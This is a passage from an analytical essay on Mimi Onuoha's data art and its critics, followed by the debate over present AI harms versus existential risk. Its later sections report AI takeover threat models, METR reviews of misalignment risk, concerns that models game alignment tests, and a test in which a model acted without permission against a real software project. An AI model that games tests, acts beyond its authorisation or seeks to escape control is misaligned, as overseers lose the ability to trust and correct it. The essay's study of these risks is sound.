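The art critic Claire Bishop (2023) makes a different complaint in *Information Overload*, arguing that much research-based art immerses viewers in data while the artists remain "reluctant to draw conclusions". Visitors typically skim display cases full of documents and images much as people skim the internet. Bishop prefers work that begins with a clear research question and offers "a signal rather than noise". In the roundtable, she said that she had meant to raise a problem, not to denounce the genre, and that she values research an artist has "metabolized" through lived experience.

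This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Ground Truths. It has a clear question (how did nobody know about the grave?), works through it in order, and starts from the place where Onuoha grew up. Bishop left film essays out of her argument partly because they are linear.

The Library is more vulnerable because visitors have to find out for themselves why each folder is empty. Some artists want this kind of participation. Anna Ridler, who makes art with AI, has said she likes to leave "10, 15, 20 percent" of a work for someone else to work out, but a folder with only a title leaves much more.

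In *Archival Research Art*, McGragh (2023) replies that Bishop's framing is Eurocentric and misses artists such as D Harding and Megan Cope, who turn research into lived cultural practice. This is a fair objection to Bishop's choice of examples, but a weaker one to her standard, which Harding's and Cope's work might well meet.

### Repeating the misuse

The most serious charge against art about data comes from Michael Lyons, a professor of image arts and science. In *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, Lyons (2020) objects that Crawford and Paglen showed women's faces to a paying public without asking the women. The artists' exhibition of faces from AI datasets, *Training Humans*, ran at the Fondazione Prada in Milan in 2019 and 2020. It included photographs of Japanese women posing facial expressions, taken from JAFFE, a dataset Lyons had created with two colleagues. The women had agreed to non-commercial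 scientific use.

Photographs of the exhibits spread across social media and news sites. Getty Images offered one for sale that clearly showed a woman from the set, who was "shocked and dismayed" when Lyons told her. Crawford had said that anyone who recognised a face could have it removed. Lyons replies that consent has to come first, and that he discovered the photographs had spread only in August 2020, months after the exhibition closed. The Fondazione Prada maintained that the use was non-commercial scientific research, which is hard to reconcile with the tickets, the catalogue on sale and a companion show at a Prada event in a Paris restaurant.

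Lyons also disputes the essay that accompanied the exhibition, Crawford and Paglen's *Excavating AI*. It treats JAFFE as a set made to train machines to recognise emotions, but Lyons says he and his colleagues made it to study how people perceive expressions. As a co-creator, he has a stake in this, and he acknowledges that others later used the images to train and test software. Crawford and Paglen were therefore wrong about JAFFE's origin but had a point about its later use. The objection about consent holds regardless of JAFFE's purpose. They could have criticised the labels with the faces masked, as Lyons did in his own illustrations.

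Lyons does not discuss Onuoha, but his objection could apply to her video Us, Aggregated 3.0 (2019). She scraped images from Google's image database that its software judged similar to her family's photographs, and placed them beside those photographs. She wanted to show the power involved in grouping people without their say. Unless she obtained permission from the strangers in those images, she exercised some of that power herself. For The Future Is Here! (2019), she asked data-labeling workers to send her photographs of the places where they worked, which is much closer to what Lyons recommends.

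### Museums and sponsors

Lyons asks what interest a fashion company might have in sponsoring an exhibition about surveillance. Lossin argues more broadly that AI art in museums helps make the technology industry's power feel normal, drawing on the critic Raymond Williams's account of hegemony, in which a ruling order lasts partly because people enjoy the culture that comes with it. Lossin mainly criticizes Refik Anadol, whose AI-generated images were installed in the lobby of New York's Museum of Modern Art. Lossin thinks far better of ImageNet Roulette, but is also troubled by critical works that use machine learning, and asks how many "pleasurable versions of the problem" artists will produce.

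Onuoha is not one of Lossin's examples, though she has institutional support. According to Broad Institute's *Mimi Onuoha*, she is an artist-in-residence at the research centre, the Victoria and Albert Museum holds her work, and the Whitney has shown it. This is not evidence that she has softened her criticism. Lossin's argument is also difficult to test, because a museum could be absorbing dissent whether the AI art it shows is flattering or hostile. A more revealing test would be whether a museum that exhibits the Library changes what data it collects about its visitors.

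### What audiences take away

Evidence about how audiences respond to AI art would help to settle several of these disputes, but Hemment, Currie and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI in the Public Eye* that few studies examine this. They cite Onuoha's work on absences in datasets as an example of such art. Their own study consisted of interviews and three online workshops in July and August 2020, which brought three artists together with engineers, social scientists and philosophers.

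The artists described tactics such as exhibiting an entire training dataset, or labelling thousands of photographs by hand to reveal the labour behind AI. Hemment and colleagues conclude that critical AI art can connect technical systems to questions of power. Their study is good evidence of what the artists intend, but it did not measure visitors' responses, and the three artists were among its authors.

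The participants also disagreed about what would count as success. Some wanted art to show how AI works, while a social scientist said that demystifying it was not an artist's responsibility. A philosopher warned against focusing too much on biased data, because removing the bias from facial recognition can make the over-policing of minorities more effective.

Researchers who do question visitors tend to ask about other things. *How Do Technological Prototypes in the Food Industry Impact People's Perception?* (2026) asked visitors to rate 13 statements on a five-point scale, including one that their trust in AI had increased after the exhibition. To rate that statement, visitors had to remember how much they had trusted AI before. Trust would also be an odd measure for Soft Zeros, because a visitor who trusts AI less afterwards may have understood the show well.

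*What's Behind the Magic?* (2025) has a better design. It staged four dance performances, two made with generative AI and two with other digital tools, and told half the audience how the dances were made only after the survey. Each combination had only one performance, so a difference could still come from the particular night. The survey was also about the technology's creative value, not what people learned.

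Audiences may even miss the subject. *Artificial Intelligence in Music and Performance* (2020) describes a stage work whose makers deliberately did not mention the AI that controlled its music and lights, and some spectators never noticed it. *Quantum at a Music Festival* (2025) found that an exhibit on quantum technology had almost no effect on visitors' attitudes, possibly because they had few beliefs for it to contradict. *Ground Truths* might have more effect on people who think they already know their town's history. To find out, researchers could randomly assign some of them to watch the film and others to read a plain account of the same facts, then ask both groups a few weeks later what a zero in a county's records means.

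## How does a focus on present harms relate to fears of AI catastrophe?

Onuoha's art and writing mostly concern harm that people have already suffered, such as the deaths of the prisoners in Sugar Land. This puts her close to the present-harms stance, the view that AI ethics should prioritize harms already done to people and the power behind them. Other researchers worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People on both sides have argued for years over which concern deserves priority.

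### What Onuoha has said about AI's future

Onuoha's longest work on AI is a 78-page booklet that she wrote with Diana Nucera, a Detroit educator and musician who performs as Mother Cyborg. According to Allied Media Projects' *Now Available*, the two met at a philanthropic conference on AI, where nobody else seemed to be asking how information about the technology would reach "regular people".

In *A People's Guide to AI*, Onuoha and Nucera (2018) mention machines turning on humans only as a film plot. They list *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* among the stories that shape ideas about AI, and write that tales of conscious machines "push us away from seeing where AI is being used now". They criticize science fiction for this distraction, not researchers who warn of catastrophe. They never discuss artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at almost any intellectual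 task, and they use the phrase "general AI" once, for AI as a whole.

One exercise in Onuoha and Nucera's booklet asks readers to imagine waking in 2084 after decades in a freezer, having fled an economic crash when the world had five years of fossil fuels left. Machines now do most of the work, everyone receives a monthly stipend, and the reader has to explain how society got there. AI does not cause the disaster. Nucera's website, Mother Cyborg, describes the booklet as a project that "resists narratives of dystopian futures".

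Onuoha and Nucera are more concerned with who controls AI now. They compare AI to a bulldozer rather than a hammer because using it takes training and a lot of money. Their main example is predictive policing, in which police send officers to places where software predicts crime based on past records. Those records show where police charged people, and police tend to be more lenient in richer areas. People who live in a supposedly high-crime area have no say in the software and may not know it exists. Onuoha and Nucera conclude that some companies may have to ask whether a system should exist at all.

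Onuoha later told Gilliams that she feared people would settle for what is easy to get, such as more data collection and models, when they need a way to think about questions that data cannot answer. She also described a loss of agency, since people often don't know which group a system has put them in and so cannot find others in the same position to organise with.

Onuoha does not take a position in either the booklet or the interview on whether AI could take over or wipe out humanity, so they are not evidence that she dismisses the danger or fears it. The arguments that follow come from other people.

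### The case for putting present harms first

In *Data Feminism*, D'Ignazio and Klein report Kate Crawford's view that coded discrimination is a bigger threat than machines smarter than humans. The reasoning might run as follows:

1. Automated systems already build racism and sexism into decisions about people's lives.
2. Machines smarter than humans do not exist, and may never exist.
3. A harm that is already happening is a bigger threat than one that may never happen.
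4. Therefore, coded discrimination is the bigger threat.

Good evidence supports the first premise, including Buolamwini and Gebru's tests of facial recognition. The second was much easier to defend in 2020, when *Data Feminism* came out, than it is now. The third is the weakest, because the size of a threat depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging organisation Signal, made a different argument in a 2023 interview with Fast Company:

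1. AI already does serious harm to people with little power.
2. Anyone who waits for AI to threaten the most privileged people before treating it as an emergency gives less weight to the people it already harms.
3. Those people do not deserve less weight.
4. Therefore, nobody should wait.

This argument is stronger than Crawford's because it does not depend on how likely a catastrophe is. But it is an argument against waiting, so someone who wants to prevent both kinds of harm can accept all of it.

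*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) makes a similar case for the global South. It quotes an earlier work by one of its authors, which accuses wealthy countries of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". The paper objects mainly to ranking existential risk first, and accepts that nobody should downplay it entirely.

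AI experts disagree among themselves too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked them to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One wrote that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not AI destroying humanity. Another thought the biggest risk was that people would rule out a catastrophe.

A third expert said catastrophe could come from slow structural harms that add up, and that it is a misconception that it has to come from rogue AI. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a similar distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" existential risk. If catastrophe can build up gradually, some of the harms Onuoha describes could be early stages of it, and reducing them would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. This argument depends on showing that the harms accumulate to that scale, and a harm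 can be terrible for the people it affects without threatening humanity.

### Does fear of catastrophe distract people?

Crawford's and Whittaker's arguments are compatible with working on both present harms and catastrophic risks. The two compete only if concern about catastrophe takes attention or money away from people already suffering harm, which critics often say it does. *WHO and artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a sustained critique of talk of catastrophe as too speculative, a cover for political motives and a distraction from current harms.

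Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. They randomly assigned participants either to a control group that saw no headlines or to a group that saw five news headlines, with opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

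Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some effects would look significant by chance, so they adjusted their P values. Researchers conventionally treat a P value below 0.05 as significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
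| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Distraction would appear as a clear negative number in one of the last six rows. The only negative result was in the second study, where people who read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

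This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about governments and funders, because they have to divide limited money between harms, while a participant can rate two harms a 9 each. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, noting that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

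*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a reply from the AI safety side, therefore goes too far in saying the experiments show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The more modest view in its title is plausible, since people who already distrust AI companies for one reason may be more willing to support rules that address another.

Campaigners against human extinction from AI also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people. Neither study can show whether institutions neglect present harms. To find that out, researchers would need records of what, if anything,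 funders and regulators cut when they took up existential risk.

### A small chance of a very large loss

In 2023, a Nature editorial told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) replies that, by a basic principle of risk management, the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that AI kills all 8 billion people, the expected loss is 8 million lives, and a programme that cut the risk by a tenth would save 800,000 lives in expectation. Few programmes against present harms could match that. But if the true chance is one in 100 million, the same programme would save eight lives in expectation.

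The answer depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can calculate from past cases, since there are none. A critic may also doubt that the programme would reduce the risk at all. Both objections are reasonable, but calling a risk "speculative" does not show that it is small enough to ignore.

Extinction would also kill the people whom AI already harms, and a lesser disaster would probably hurt those with the least money and protection the most. Whittaker's concern for people with little power is therefore also a reason to prevent a catastrophe. This does not answer her objection to waiting, because a slightly lower chance of extinction does not help someone who has just lost a job to a biased program.

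### What changed in 2026

The warnings became much more urgent in November 2026. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation when he gave that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he began by saying the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and people could no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military.

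Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in an AI takeover. Even if they did not, he expected a takeover to end human self-determination, which would be an existential catastrophe if permanent. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that the board member, speaking as a private citizen, later put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer 10% than 1%. One of his reasons was that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

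The evaluation group METR reached a calmer conclusion about the models that existed in July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

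In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged the catastrophic risks from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Christiano and METR do not contradict each other, because METR assessed existing models and Christiano was mostly talking about future ones. If existing models are safe mainly because their capabilities are weak, METR's findings will become less reassuring as models improve. But Christiano's 50% estimate of the chance of a takeover is his personal judgement. METR's findings do not establish it, and people who share his concern could reasonably choose a much lower figure.

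The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported in October that a model had acted without permission against a real software project during a test, though it caused no real-world harm. After this, the idea that AI systems might act against people in ways nobody authorised is hard to call speculative. Whether such isolated acts could lead to systems that no government could stop remains uncertain. The incident also does not fit neatly into a dispute between present and future harms, because it involved real people who had not agreed to take part.

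### Developers who judge themselves

People who focus on present harms and people who fear catastrophe both distrust companies that assess their own products. In 2018, Onuoha and Nucera objected that companies protect algorithms as trade secrets, so the people affected cannot check whether the algorithms are fair. Safety researchers now have a similar complaint about catastrophic risk. Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

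METR had much wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may be a sincere safety reason, but it also protects a commercial advantage. Lucchesi's organisation also withholds its database, but it does so for the families of the missing and murdered, whereas Anthropic withheld evidence about its own conduct.

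Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on companies' opaque judgement. Companies publish results from tests of their models' alignment, but Cotra points out it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game those tests.

The two sides disagree more about who should judge AI systems. In METR's approach, an outside expert with access to confidential evidence does this. Onuoha and Nucera want the communities affected by a system to have a say in it, which could include rejecting it. An expert might correctly certify that a model is unlikely to seize power, while the residents of a heavily policed neighbourhood still have no say in how the police use it.

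Onuoha and Nucera write that the use of AI "comes down to the question of who has power". Christiano's warning is also about power, since he fears that humans will lose it to machines. For those who focus on present harms, many people have already lost power to the companies and governments that run the machines.

### Incident reports as a missing dataset

In September 2026, METR's president told a US Senate subcommittee that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed" from AI systems (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). New laws in California and New York should produce some of that information. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act,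 which takes effect in January 2027, requires them to report within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Onuoha's idea of a missing dataset fits these laws fairly well, though she did not develop it for them. AI companies record a great deal about their models, but the public has had no reliable count of dangerous failures. People exposed to those failures have a strong claim to know about them, which meets the part of her definition that says the data ought to exist. The companies with the best records also had little incentive to publish embarrassing ones, which is her first reason why data goes missing, but fines give them an incentive to report.

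The laws fill only part of the gap. SB 53 covers incidents connected with catastrophic risk, or with death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model. A welfare program that wrongly stops a family's payments would not normally qualify, so much of what Onuoha calls algorithmic violence would still not be counted.

Developers also do most of the reporting, so their count could fall far short, as the FBI's count of hate crimes did. A year with no reported AI incidents could mean that developers had none, failed to notice them or kept quiet. Outsiders would struggle to tell which, because SB 53 exempts individual reports from public-records requests and provides for anonymised summaries instead. Members of the public can also report incidents to California, which offers a partial check, but only on failures they notice.
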